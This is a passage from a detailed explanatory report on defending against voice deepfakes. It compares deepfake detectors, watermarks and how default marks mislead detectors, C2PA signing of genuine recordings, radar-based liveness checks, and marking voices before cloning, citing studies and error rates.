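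Added noise had little effect in the same study, so poor sound quality can't be the whole explanation. The loudspeaker and the room probably blur the fine traces that the detector relies on. When Müller and colleagues trained the detector with simulated echoes, based on measurements from the test rooms and devices, the EER fell to 11%. A developer wouldn't have those measurements for an unfamiliar room.

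Replay can also make detectors flag genuine speech as fake. In some older training collections, the fake clips are noisier than the genuine ones, and Müller and colleagues warn that detectors trained on these collections can flag every re-recorded clip as fake, including genuine ones.

Loudspeakers therefore weaken detectors as well as marks, so a platform can't count on one method to work where the other has failed.

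### What open weights give the defender

Detector developers can download an open generator on the day it comes out and generate as much training speech as they need. They know that every clip is fake, and they can choose the voices, languages and kinds of audio degradation. With a hosted service, they must pay for the speech and comply with the service's terms, and the company may replace the model without notice. A downloaded model doesn't change, so training examples from it stay useful for as long as people use that model.

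Wang, Ge and Yamagishi (2025), in *Towards Data Drift Monitoring for Speech Deepfake Detection*, measured how much this helps. They started with a large XLS-R detector trained on ASVspoof 2019 and ASVspoof 5, and tested it on 54 generators from the previous eight years. Its EER was 0.4% on the oldest group and 6.4% on the newest. They then trained it on eight more hours of fakes, with an equal amount of genuine speech, and tested it on the newest group again:

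- Fakes from the oldest generators lowered the EER to 4.0%.
- Fakes from the second-newest group lowered it to 1.5%.
- Fakes from the newest generators themselves lowered it to 0.6%.

Eight hours of speech is little enough that an open generator could produce it in about a day on a good graphics card. Half an hour, however, made almost no difference. The extra genuine speech came from the same collection as the genuine clips in the test, which may explain why even the oldest fakes helped. It doesn't explain why newer fakes helped more than older ones, because that collection was used each time.

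The result for the second-newest group is encouraging. New models often share methods with recent ones, so a regularly updated detector may be partly ready for the next release.

Open models also make very large training sets possible. For *AUDETER*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used 11 open text-to-speech systems and 10 vocoders to produce 3 million clips, or more than 4,500 hours of speech. Existing detectors did poorly on them. After training on the new clips, a detector based on XLS-R had an EER of 1.87% on In-the-Wild, compared with a leaderboard result of 7.5% for a version of the same design trained on older data. More variety can also do harm, because generators that leave very obvious traces can dominate the training. The researchers therefore left those generators out at first and added them once the detector had learned more general cues.

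These benefits depend on somebody updating the detector, and deceivers have the advantage until that happens. A bank that installs a detector and doesn't update it for two years will gradually lose protection, perhaps without noticing. Wang, Ge and Yamagishi found that software can measure how much incoming fakes differ from familiar ones, which could warn the bank to update its detector. *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (2026) applies a similar idea to single clips, comparing each one with the detector's training data to estimate whether the detector's decision is trustworthy.

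Deceivers can also fine-tune an open generator or replace its decoder, which may change the traces that a detector was trained to find. If the detector is open too, they can test a clip on it before posting and adjust the clip until it passes. King describes one such attack, which trains a filter to remove a generator's telltale features.

### When most flagged clips are genuine

False alarms make up a larger share of flagged clips when fakes are rarer. Suppose a platform receives a million clips and one in 1,000 is fake, instead of one in 100 as in the earlier example. Its detector misses 5% of fakes and flags 5% of genuine clips. It catches 950 of the 1,000 fakes but also flags 49,950 of the 999,000 genuine clips, so only about 2% of the 50,900 flagged clips are fake.

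The next table shows how the share changes with a better detector and with more fakes. The 1.5% column roughly matches the best overall result on the leaderboard.

| Fakes among the clips | Flagged clips that are fake, 5% errors | Flagged clips that are fake, 1.5% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 6% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 40% |
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 98.5% |

In the first row, even the better detector would be wrong on 94% of the clips it flagged. For half of the flagged clips to be fake at that row's share of fakes, the detector would have to flag only about 1 in 1,000 genuine clips while still catching nearly all the fakes.

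This can be tolerable when the detector only decides which clips or callers get a further check. A newsroom that receives 1,000 clips a day would have about 51 to check, a manageable number, and one of them would probably be fake. A bank could ask flagged callers for a second proof of identity, which would delay 5% of its genuine customers by a minute or two.

The same detector would be unacceptable for automatically deleting posts, labelling them as AI-generated or blocking bank accounts, because about 98% of those decisions would be wrong. It would also be a poor basis for an accusation in court or at work, because a score gives the accused nothing specific to answer. King considers research on explaining a detector's decisions to be at an early stage.

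Detectors are more useful when someone already has a reason to doubt a clip. If a fact-checker thinks a recording is as likely to be fake as genuine, a flag from a detector that misclassifies 5% of fake clips and 5% of genuine ones raises the probability that the recording is fake to 95%, and no flag lowers it to 5%.

Those figures hold only if the error rate applies to the generator behind the clip. In the June audit, the detector recognised 52% of clips from the smaller VibeVoice model. If it also flagged 5% of genuine speech, a rate the audit didn't measure on comparable recordings, a flag would still raise the fact-checker's estimate from 50% to about 91%. Without a flag, the estimate should fall only to about 34%, because the clip could still easily come from a generator that the detector handles badly.

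## How default marking can mislead deepfake detectors

Marks and detectors often fail on different clips, so companies recommend using both. Resemble AI, which makes Chatterbox and the Perth mark, also sells a deepfake detector. On its product page *PerTh Watermarker*, the company describes the mark as a way to answer "did this come from us?" and the detector as a way to answer "is this synthetic at all?" King also recommends marking as a supplement to detection, because detection will never be perfect.

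In June 2026, Müller and Debus showed that marking synthetic speech by default can damage detectors trained on that speech. Both work at Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute for applied security, and Müller also works on deepfake detection at Resemble AI. The company's own mark misled a commercial detector more than any other mark they tested.

### Learning that marked means fake

A detector can learn accidental differences between fake and genuine speech, such as a mark that appears only on the fakes, instead of traces of synthesis. Suppose a developer generates fakes with Chatterbox as released and takes genuine speech from audiobooks. The Perth mark will then be on every fake and no genuine clip.

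Traces of synthesis vary between voices, sentences and generators, but the mark is much the same everywhere. Resemble AI designed it so that a neural network could find it after compression or editing, and claims nearly 100% accuracy for its reader in the *Chatterbox Turbo* model card. A detector is also a neural network, so it can learn to recognise the mark without decoding any message. Once it can use the mark to separate the training clips perfectly, it has few errors left to correct, so further training does little to teach it the fainter traces of synthesis.

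The silences in older ASVspoof collections were a strong shortcut too. Müller and Debus cite earlier work in which the length of the silences alone predicted a clip's label with up to 85% accuracy. Newer detectors still have this weakness. In *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026), Rubio, Bello and colleagues altered various properties of test clips and found that changes to the stretches without speech affected an XLS-R detector most. A developer can see silences in a plot of the waveform, but an inaudible mark is easier to overlook, especially if the developer doesn't know that a generator adds one.

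A detector that has learned this shortcut may miss a fake that has no mark. It may also flag a genuine recording because someone has added a mark to it. Adding a mark takes no skill when the marking program is public.

### Two detectors with different training clips

Müller and Debus trained two copies of the small detector AASIST on ASVspoof 2019 with identical settings. They added Perth to every fake in one copy's training set and marked nothing in the control's. They trimmed the silences so that neither copy could rely on them, and repeated the training three times. They tested both copies on 71,237 clips, varying which ones had the mark, and on two other collections. The table gives average EERs.

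| Test clips | Control | Trained on marked fakes |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019, only fakes marked | 10.7% | 0.7% |
| ASVspoof 2019, nothing marked | 13.8% | 31.2% |
| ASVspoof 2019, only genuine speech marked | 16.4% | 74.6% |
| ASVspoof 2019, everything marked | 12.9% | 17.4% |
| ASVspoof 2021 (LA), nothing marked | 14.3% | 23.0% |
| In-the-Wild, nothing marked | 18.7% | 27.4% |

A developer could easily miss the problem, because the damaged detector looks nearly perfect, and far better than the control, when the test fakes have the same mark as the training fakes. When the test fakes lack the mark, its EER is more than twice the control's. It also does almost 9 points worse than the control on the two other collections, so the damage extends to ordinary fakes that never had a mark.

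When only genuine speech is marked, the detector tends to score genuine clips as more suspicious than fakes, and no threshold can correct that.

At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the detector flagged 58% of genuine clips once they were marked, compared with 0.3% for the control. It also missed 80% of unmarked fakes, compared with 37%. When every clip is marked, the EER is only 17.4%, but the detector still flags 58% of genuine clips at the fixed threshold. Marking every clip raises all the scores, so a higher threshold could still separate many genuine clips from fakes, but a platform that had already chosen its threshold would flag more than half of its genuine speech.

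Müller and Debus conclude that the training caused these errors, because the control's results barely changed. The control's EER ranged from 10.7% when only the fakes had marks to 16.4% when only the genuine clips did, while the other detector's ranged from 0.7% to 74.6%. The control's small variation suggests that Perth itself may slightly resemble the traces left by synthesis.

The same pattern appeared in two other designs, Nes2Net and TCM-ADD. After training on marked fakes, these had EERs of 0.3% and 0.5% when the test fakes were marked, and 20.2% and 21.9% when they weren't. With marks only on genuine speech, the EERs were 80.3% and 67.0%. The controls' EERs stayed between 5.4% and 10.8% throughout.

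### The test of a commercial detector

To find out whether a product already in use had this problem, Müller and Debus built *WASP*, a public collection of about 7,000 clips in English, German, French and Mandarin. It pairs each of about 1,000 synthetic and 400 genuine clips with marked copies. The copies differ from the original only in the mark, so any change in a detector's score must come from the mark.

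The synthetic clips come from the six open generators listed earlier. Müller and Debus write in the paper that they disabled built-in marking in all six, but their notes on the collection list a default mark for only four. Kyutai has none, and marking is optional in Orpheus.

The researchers sent English clips to a commercial detector from an unnamed vendor through its public interface. The detector returns a score from 0% (certainly genuine) to 100% (certainly fake). The next table covers genuine speech only, with 100 clips for each mark.

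| Mark added to genuine speech | Clips flagged as fake | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 7.8% |
| Perth | 13% | 19.3% |
| SilentCipher | 10% | 13.1% |
| All four | 8% | 15.9% |
| AudioSeal | 7% | 13.0% |
| WavMark | 0% | 4.3% |

The effect of Perth is probably real, because the average score also more than doubled, but its size is uncertain. 13 false positives in 100 clips are compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 21%. The 7 false positives with AudioSeal are too close to the original 4 to be strong evidence of an effect by themselves.

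The vendor confirmed that it had trained the detector on large amounts of speech from Chatterbox, Chatterbox-Turbo and DramaBox, all of which add Perth by default. Müller and Debus suspect that the training data also included some speech with SilentCipher and AudioSeal marks, but none with WavMark. That would explain the order of the results, but the vendor confirmed only the Perth-marked speech. The result for all four marks combined fits this explanation less well, since the combination includes Perth but caused fewer false positives than Perth alone. Resemble AI concedes in its summary of their work that outsiders can't verify the vendor's explanation.

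The detector caught nearly all fakes even when the mark was removed. Its average score was about 99% with or without a mark.

### Why the commercial detector still caught unmarked fakes

In the controlled experiment, every fake training clip was marked, so an unmarked training clip was always genuine. Müller and Debus say the commercial detector performed better because it was trained at a much larger scale and so learned real traces of synthesis as well as the mark.

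Such a detector can still wrongly flag marked speech. Suppose half of the training clips are fake, a third of the fakes have Perth, and no genuine clip does. An unmarked clip still has a 40% chance of being fake, so the detector has to learn traces of synthesis to classify unmarked clips. But every marked clip in the training data is fake, so treating the mark as proof of a fake never causes an error in training.

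The result is less reassuring for new generators. At least three of the six generators in WASP were in the vendor's training data, so the detector had learned their traces. Müller and Debus don't report separate results for unfamiliar generators, where a detector has fewer useful traces and might depend more on the mark.

### Support and conflict from other studies

No independent group seems to have repeated the speech experiment, but Wang, Liu and Sun (2025) ran a closely related one on video in *RobustSora*. They tested ten detectors on generated videos with visible marks and real videos without them. When they erased the marks, the share of generated videos that the detectors caught fell by 3.7 to 9.4 percentage points. When they pasted the mark of OpenAI's Sora 2 onto real videos, the share correctly classified as real fell by 6 to 9 points for eight of the ten detectors. Erasing an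 unmarked patch of the same size lowered accuracy by at most 2 points, so damage from the editing explains only a small part of the loss.

Marks can also make detectors less accurate when they weren't trained on marked audio. In *The Impact of Audio Watermarking on Audio Anti-Spoofing Countermeasures*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) marked three-quarters of the clips in the In-the-Wild dataset, both genuine and fake. The EER of a detector built on XLS-R rose from 7.3% to 7.5% with AudioSeal and to 9.9% with WavMark.

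In *On the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Audio Watermarking*, Yong, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) report a far larger effect on one dataset. WavMark raised the EERs of seven detectors from 2–11% to about 30% on ASVspoof 2021 (LA), but barely changed most results on In-the-Wild. The researchers suggest that detectors rely on more fragile cues in ASVspoof 2021 because its recordings are cleaner. If that is right, the stable control in Müller and Debus's experiment may be unusual.

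However, there are reasons to doubt the 30% figure. All seven detectors, strong and weak, ended up between 29.3% and 30.8%, which looks more like a fault in the marked test files than seven separate failures. When Zhang and colleagues tested one of the same detector designs on the same collection with a mixture of nine marks, including WavMark, the detector's EER rose only from 3.0% to 3.7%.

### Marking both classes in training

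Developers can remove the shortcut by making the mark equally common in genuine and fake training clips. Müller and Debus retrained AASIST on the original training set plus a copy in which every clip, genuine or fake, had the Perth mark. Half of each class was then marked, so the mark no longer helped the detector predict the label.

On unmarked clips, the retrained detector had an EER of 14.4% on ASVspoof 2019, 14.6% on ASVspoof 2021 and 17.4% on In-the-Wild. These EERs are close to the control's and far lower than those of the detector trained only on marked fakes. Adding Perth to genuine speech now changed the false positive rate by less than one percentage point.

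Müller and Debus tested this remedy only with Perth, and it may not work on unfamiliar marks, as results from Zhang and colleagues suggest. Zhang's team trained a detector on data in which half of the clips, some real and some fake, had one of nine marks. They then tested it on In-the-Wild, with other kinds of marks on three-quarters of the clips. The detector had an EER of 15.7%, compared with 13.4% for one trained only on unmarked speech. It also did slightly worse on unmarked clips. The training data did not include both a marked and an unmarked version of every clip, which may partly explain why the result differs from Müller and Debus's. Developers may still need to add each new mark to the training data as generators adopt it.

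Developers can put a speech generator's mark on genuine recordings only if they have a program that adds it. Perth, AudioSeal and SilentCipher are public, but ElevenLabs adds SynthID on its own servers, so outside developers have no obvious way to add it themselves.

A mark in a generator's weights creates a similar difficulty. A developer could mark genuine speech by passing it through the marked decoder, but this would also add the decoder's traces of synthesis. Training a detector to classify those clips as genuine would teach it to ignore traces it needs to detect deepfakes. The kind of mark best suited to open release may therefore be the hardest to neutralise in a detector's training data.

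Detector developers can more easily handle open generators with a separate marking step, because they can switch the step off and collect unmarked fakes, as Müller and Debus did for WASP. Deceivers can use the same control over the code to avoid marks.

The need for such precautions is likely to grow. EU law now requires providers to mark synthetic speech, so more of the fakes that developers collect will have marks, while most genuine recordings still won't. Developers can check whether a detector relies on marks by scoring the same clip with and without each common mark.

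### Keeping the mark reader and the detector apart

Müller and Debus accept that a mark is useful evidence when nobody is trying to deceive. But because an attacker can add or remove a mark, they want detectors to ignore marks and a separate tool to read them.

Keeping the mark reader separate from the detector matters most when their results disagree. Suppose someone adds Perth to a genuine recording of a politician. The mark reader reports a mark, but a detector that ignores marks will usually classify the speech as genuine, so a fact-checker can see that the mark may be forged. A detector that has learned to treat the mark as a sign of fake speech may instead classify the recording as fake. This would seem to confirm the mark reader's result, although both are responding to the same mark. At the rates Müller and Debus measured, the damaged AASIST detector would make this error on 58% of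 such recordings and the commercial detector on 13%.

Fact-checkers would see the conflict only if they ran both tools. ElevenLabs' Audio Detector is designed to use its classifier only when it finds no mark, so a forged mark would prevent the classifier from running.

A separate reader can also make mistakes. In *Tokens Change, Structure Endures*, AudioSeal's reader detected marks in 46% to 75% of unmarked clips from three speech models after eight passes through EnCodec. Most clips undergo much less processing, but a deepfake detector can't be used to check for such errors if it has learned to respond to the same signal.

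Some researchers deliberately combine marks with traces of synthesis. *FakeMark* (2025) describes a mark tied to these traces and meant to identify the generator that made a clip. Such traces partly survive neural codecs that destroy many ordinary marks, so the combination could make attribution more robust. But the mark reader and a deepfake detector would then depend on some of the same evidence, and processing that removed it could defeat both.

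## Signing or marking genuine recordings instead

Marks and deepfake detectors are meant to identify synthetic speech, so they have to work against people who want them to fail. Authenticating genuine speech reverses that incentive, because a newsroom or politician who wants listeners to believe a recording has good reason to sign it and keep the signature intact. An opponent who strips the signature leaves the recording unauthenticated but doesn't make any fake look more genuine.

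Open release also matters much less here. A generator's weights may be enough to imitate a voice, but they don't contain the secret key a newsroom uses to sign its files. A better generator is no better at forging signatures, so nobody has to update the system when a new model comes out.

Signatures could also help when someone dismisses a genuine recording as fake. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, recalls that the human rights group WITNESS began building tools for recording trustworthy footage about fifteen years ago, partly because people were claiming that real footage from places such as Syria was false. Young, Vaughan and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) argue in *Media Integrity and Authentication* that "certifying reality itself" must now be a priority.

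### How C2PA signs an audio file

Suppose a reporter records an interview on a device that supports C2PA, the main standard for signed metadata. The device does four things:

1. It computes a hash of the audio, a short code calculated from the file's bytes. Changing even one byte produces a different code. C2PA calls this a hard binding, because the code matches only this exact file.
2. It puts the hash into a record called a manifest, along with statements about the recording's origin, such as which device made it.
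3. It signs the record with a private key. If possible, it also gets a timestamp from an outside authority, which proves that the signature existed at that time.
4. It stores the record in the file.

Anyone who receives the untouched file can recompute the hash, check the signature and look up the signer on a list of trusted signers. The last check is essential because anyone can create a key and sign a file with it. If all three checks succeed, the recipient knows the audio hasn't changed since that signer signed it.

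The signer doesn't necessarily vouch for everything in the record. C2PA separates the signer's own statements from those from elsewhere. If the reporter types in the interviewee's name, for example, the device can include it among the statements the signer doesn't vouch for.

Now suppose the reporter converts the file to MP3 with ordinary software and posts it. Re-encoding changes nearly every byte, so the hash no longer matches. The mismatch tells a verifier that the file has changed, but not whether someone compressed it or altered an answer. If the software or the platform dropped the record, the verifier has no record to check.

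When someone edits a signed recording, editing software that supports C2PA can write a new record for the edited file. The software lists the original recording as an ingredient, keeps the original's record, and signs the result. The verifier then relies on the software's account of what changed, because the hash in the original's record matches only the original file.

### Finding a lost record

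C2PA also allows soft bindings, which connect a copy to its record even when the copy's bytes differ from the original's. The newsroom can hide a watermark in the audio that points to the record, or store a fingerprint, a compact description computed from the sound. If a copy has been stripped of its record, a verifier can read the watermark or compute the fingerprint, then use it to look up the record in an online store.

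A fingerprint adds nothing to the sound, so an archive can use it for recordings already in circulation. But every lookup risks matching the wrong recording, and the risk grows with the size of the registry. Kazempourradi and colleagues estimate that a service with millions of files needs a false-match rate of 1 in 10 million or lower for each comparison. Even at that rate, a lookup among a million recordings would return a wrong match about one time in ten. When Kazempourradi and colleagues put watermarked and fingerprinted copies through the same processing, the fingerprints identified more of the audio.

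A verifier also has to know which soft-binding method the newsroom used and have access to it. In September 2026, C2PA's list of these methods had 44 watermarks and 9 fingerprints, and only one of the fingerprints was an open standard. People checking for AI watermarks have a similar problem when they must try one company's reader after another.

A soft binding doesn't prove that a copy is faithful. If someone cuts the word "not" out of an answer, the rest of the clip can still lead a verifier to the record of the full interview. C2PA therefore forbids using a soft binding as a hard one. To find the missing word, the verifier has to compare the clip with the original, so the newsroom has to make the original available.

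| What the verifier finds | What follows | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Matching hash, valid signature, trusted signer | The audio is unchanged since signing | Whether the sound was genuine when the device signed it |
| Valid signature, but the hash doesn't match | Something changed after signing | Whether the change was harmless |
| No record in the file, but a soft binding leads to one | The clip probably comes from a signed recording | What someone cut, added or rearranged |
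| No record and no match | Almost nothing | Whether the clip is genuine |

### Valid signatures on fake speech

If someone plays a cloned voice through a loudspeaker into a signing recorder, the recorder will sign it. The hash will match and the signature will be valid, because the device did record that sound. Young and colleagues stress that valid provenance data doesn't prove that the content is true, and that the listener still has to decide how far to trust the signer.

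This trick may work better with sound than with pictures. People can often recognise a photo of a screen, but a re-recorded voice has no such reliable cue, according to *Proving what's authentic for the human ear*, a 2026 article in RedTech magazine. Deepfake detectors also missed many more fakes after replay in the tests described earlier, so running a detector on the signed file wouldn't fully solve the problem.

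An attacker can also feed a fake to the device electronically, without a loudspeaker. Han, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *VoxAnchor* that a compromised recorder can insert forged audio and still sign it validly. Phones make this harder by keeping the signing key in a protected chip and checking that the camera app is genuine. Even so, Buchanan (2026), in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, published an AI-generated image whose valid signature presents it as an unedited photo from Google's Pixel camera app.

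No generator can forge a signature without the key, but an attacker may be able to get a device to sign a fake. This still takes more work than generating unmarked speech, and it requires a suitable device. Young and colleagues conclude that an ordinary recorder signing offline can't give high-confidence results, and they want device makers to build secure hardware into recorders. Since version 2.3, C2PA's signing certificates can show how secure the device is, so a checking tool could treat weakly protected recorders differently from well-protected ones.

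If a newsroom's key leaks, anyone who has it can sign in the newsroom's name until the newsroom revokes it. Revoking the key also invalidates records without a timestamp, including those on genuine recordings. Timestamped records can remain valid, but so could those on forgeries made before anyone noticed the leak.

### Microphones that look for a speaker

One response to replay is to check that a living person is producing the sound. OriginStory, a company founded by researchers at Arizona State University, proposed this in the Voice Cloning Challenge, a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) contest. The FTC named the company among the winners in April 2024. Its device measures vocal fold vibration and mouth movement while a microphone records the sound. If the measurements match the recording, the device marks or signs the audio as human.

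In its entry, *Authenticating the human origin of voice at the time of recording*, OriginStory claimed an error rate below 0.004% and "fool-proof evidence" that the speech comes from a human. The entry doesn't give the number of speakers or trials, or state whether the errors were rejected humans or accepted fakes. A rate of 0.004% is 1 in 25,000, and showing that the true rate is no higher would take about 92,000 independent trials without an error. Arizona State University, in *Grounding media in the human body in the age of AI*, reports that the team built its algorithms with data from about 100 people. Reaching 92,000 trials with 100 people would take 920 from each, and trials from the same person would not be fully independent.

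The hardware plans have also changed. In 2024 OriginStory expected to use sensors already in many devices, although NPR's *The government announced winners of a contest* reported that year that not all recording equipment had them. By November 2025, according to The State Press's *AI or human?*, the team was describing a separate unit that might clip onto a computer monitor. The RedTech article, which OriginStory's chief executive co-wrote, describes a radar sensor beside the microphone that manufacturers could build into headsets, laptops and "eventually, phones". The university describes the prototype's results as strong in controlled settings but gives no figures.

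Han and colleagues tested a similar idea in more detail. Their system, VoxAnchor, points a small radar at the speaker's throat from 25 centimetres away. The radar picks up tiny vibrations of the skin, and a neural network compares them with the sound in 0.3-second segments. A loudspeaker fails the comparison because its rigid surface also vibrates at the high frequencies that the throat's soft tissue damps.

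In the experiment, 21 volunteers read set passages in English or Chinese. VoxAnchor distinguished matching from mismatched pairs of radar and sound with an equal error rate (EER) of 1.7%. It accepted more than 97% of genuine speech, fewer than 5% of recordings played through a loudspeaker, and almost no synthetic speech played the same way.

The researchers also altered single words in the audio and left the radar signal unchanged. The table gives EERs.

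| Change to the word | Best detector using sound alone | Comparison of lip movements and sound | VoxAnchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 13.1% | 10.9% | 3.0% |
| Replaced with another speaker's word | 18.8% | 12.1% | 4.2% |
| Replaced with the same speaker's word | 32.7% | 18.7% | 4.7% |

The advantage is greatest when the replacement word comes from the same speaker, because the sound alone then gives few clues. The hash already reveals such changes if they are made after a device signs the file, so the radar is useful for catching earlier ones.

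These results are promising, but the test conditions were favourable. In the main test, the network had already learned from other recordings of the same 21 people, who sat close to the radar and read aloud. Han and colleagues also assume that attackers can't tamper with the radar, and they exclude attacks that replace both signals with another matching pair. Both VoxAnchor and OriginStory check that a person is speaking but not who that person is, so a skilled human mimic would pass.

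### Phone calls, archives and edited interviews

Signing a file doesn't help someone who hears a cloned voice on the phone, because a call has no finished file to hash and networks re-encode the sound in transit. C2PA has supported live video since version 2.3 by hashing it in segments, but it doesn't cover ordinary phone calls.

OriginStory wants to put its signal into the call and show the listener an icon when a human is speaking. Its first prototypes are separate units that work with conferencing programs such as Zoom. This could suit a bank or a company that equips all its staff. For calls from strangers, the icon would help only if most genuine callers had the equipment, because until then nearly every genuine call would also lack the icon.

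Archives can sign older recordings now, but a new signature shows only that the archive vouches for the file today, not that a recording dated 1998 existed in 1998. Its value depends on how carefully the archive has kept its tapes and on whether listeners trust the archive. Signing early is still worthwhile because a timestamp from 2026 rules out any generator released later as the source.

Edited interviews raise a different difficulty. A radio producer might cut an hour of tape to four minutes, remove background noise and add music. C2PA can record these steps, but a single program that doesn't support it can break the chain. Even a complete record may be hard to interpret, because noise-removal software may rebuild a voice with a neural network. An accurate record could then label the speech as modified by AI even though the interviewee said every word. Young and colleagues expect most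 media to become a mixture of genuine and synthetic material, and want checking tools to show where in a file the edits are.

### Honest people who don't sign

Some honest people have good reason not to sign their recordings, though the case for signatures assumes they will want to. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, relates a scenario from a WITNESS report. A documentary filmmaker uses production software that supports C2PA and asked for her name, email address and country when she installed it. If her files' records include those details, footage she passes to reporters anonymously could identify her. An employee who secretly records a manager faces the same risk.

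Designers can reduce the privacy risk of signing. According to Red Hot Cyber, Pixel phones sign each photo with a new, single-use key, so nobody can link two photos through their keys. But if someone exposes one forgery, its key won't help them find others from the same phone. C2PA also lets an editor remove statements from an earlier record. A newsroom could check a source's recording, remove the identifying details and sign the result itself, but listeners would then have to trust the newsroom instead of the original device.

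People without a signature may also find that nobody believes them. The World Privacy Forum warns that the mere absence of C2PA metadata can lower trust in a recording, and the danger grows as more people sign. Suppose a listener thinks a clip is as likely to be fake as genuine, and that no fakes have valid signatures:

| Share of genuine recordings with a signature | Chance that an unsigned clip is fake |
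|---|---|
| 1% | 50.3% |
| 30% | 59% |
| 95% | 95% |

If only 1% of genuine recordings are signed, a listener can infer almost nothing from a missing signature. If 95% are signed, it would be reasonable to doubt unsigned clips, yet 1 in 20 genuine recordings would still be unsigned. Those would probably come disproportionately from people with old phones and from sources who had to stay anonymous, such as whistleblowers. The anonymous sources' recordings may matter most to the public, and high adoption would make them easier to dismiss.

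### Signed photos and unsigned sound

By late 2026, support for signing photos was well ahead of support for signing sound. Lynch and Hanna (2025) announced in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* that Google's Pixel 10 phones would attach C2PA records to every photo from the camera app. Several makers of professional cameras had added similar features. In September 2026 Apple announced a signing feature for the iPhone 18 Pro, which Gregory describes as a photography feature.

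The next step was to sign video. In May 2026, Jetstream Blog reported in *Google Pixel 8, 9, and 10 to Add C2PA Content Credentials* that those phones would do so within weeks. A hash of a video file would normally cover its soundtrack too, so someone who wanted a signed recording of a speech could film it. But if the sound were extracted for a podcast or radio programme, it would no longer match the hash.

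Audio-only files could already carry C2PA records in MP3, WAV, FLAC and Broadcast Wave formats in 2024, and C2PA (2026) added OGG Vorbis in version 2.3. However, no phone maker seems to have announced that its voice-recording app signs what it captures, and the RedTech article described audio as the remaining gap in the spring of 2026. Both its writers work for companies that sell authentication, so they have an interest in saying so, but phone makers' announcements are consistent with this. SoundPatrol, a company that checks C2PA records in recorded music, credits the standard's audio task force with moving the field "from theory toward operational reality", which suggests that signing was not yet routine.

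Much of the audio with C2PA records may be synthetic. Hanna (2026) reports in *Introducing Credentio* that nearly 40 Google products had added records to tens of billions of generated files, including audio. A verifier therefore has to read the record as well as check its signature, since a validly signed record may label the clip as AI-generated.

Broadcasters had begun to get certificates. IPTC's *Origin Verified News Publishers List* includes Agence France-Presse, Deutsche Welle, France Télévisions and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. A listed publisher can sign files that others can trace to it, but being listed doesn't show that it signs its radio programmes. Among platforms, TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, and, according to the RedTech article, LinkedIn and YouTube use provenance records.

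California's AB 853 will push recorder makers to offer signing or something similar from 2028. Young and colleagues worry that the law's wording could also lead platforms to display ordinary unsigned metadata, which anyone can edit.

### Marking a voice before someone clones it

People can also mark their own recordings before publishing them, in the hope that any clone made from them will reproduce the mark. The cloner controls the generator's code and weights, but not the signal already in the recordings. If the method works, it applies to both open and hosted generators, including ones whose developers never considered marking.

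Liu, Zhang and colleagues designed Timbre, one of the marks in the earlier robustness tests, for this purpose (*Detecting Voice Cloning Attacks via Timbre Watermarking*, 2023). Cloned speech has new words and a new length, so a watermark reader can't look for the message at a particular moment. Timbre's embedder therefore converts the recording into a map of frequencies over time and writes the whole message across the frequencies, repeating it at every moment. The reader averages its readings over time. In recordings used to train a generator, the mark is a constant feature of the voice, much like its natural tone.

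The mark also has to survive the cloning process. Liu and colleagues looked for steps that different cloning methods share, including adjusting the volume, discarding part of the signal and rebuilding the waveform. They simulated these steps during training, so they didn't have to simulate every generator.

They report that the reader recovered the mark from speech produced by several generators, including Tacotron 2 and FastSpeech 2, and by the existing cloning tools PaddleSpeech, Voice-Cloning-App and so-vits-svc. Two older watermarks failed completely because their readers depended on the timing of the original recording.

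*AudioMarkNet* adds a mark to recordings that carries over to generators people fine-tune on them. The mark also withstood ordinary processing and attacks that its developers designed specifically against it.

Because the speaker's genuine recordings carry such a mark, finding it in a clip shows only that the clip probably derives from them, as a copy or a clone. To tell which, someone has to check whether the speaker ever published those words. This would be fairly easy for a voice actor with a complete catalogue, but harder for a politician who speaks in public every day. A detector that has learned to associate marks with fakes might also flag the politician's genuine marked speeches.

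Another FTC entry, DeFake, tries to prevent cloning by adding small disturbances to a recording to interfere with cloning software. Liu and colleagues object that an earlier method of this kind needed so much noise that it harmed the original voice, and that it required knowing which cloning method would be used.

### When the cloner has other recordings

A clone made from unmarked recordings won't have the mark, and the speaker can't prevent this by marking everything from now on. Old interviews are still in circulation, other people can record a public speech, and a scammer can record a phone call. Qwen3-TTS needs only three seconds of a voice to clone it, so even a short unmarked clip is enough.

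The method suits people whose voice reaches the public through only a few channels, such as a new audiobook narrator whose publisher marks every file. It gives very little protection to a politician who has already been on air for twenty years.

Cloning a voice from a three-second sample may defeat the mark even when the sample has one. The experiments with Timbre and AudioMarkNet mainly concern generators that train on marked recordings and so have many chances to learn the mark. A generator like Qwen3-TTS can instead condense a short sample into a list of numbers describing the voice, which need not preserve a faint mark. If the generator converts the sample to codec tokens, the mark is also unlikely to survive, since several neural codecs largely erase Timbre's mark. A cloner could also try to remove the mark by running the sample through a noise suppressor first.

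Researchers could probably design a mark that survives these steps, since newer watermarks survive several neural codecs well. They would then have to test whether the mark carries over from a three-second sample into new sentences, which is harder than surviving in the sample itself.
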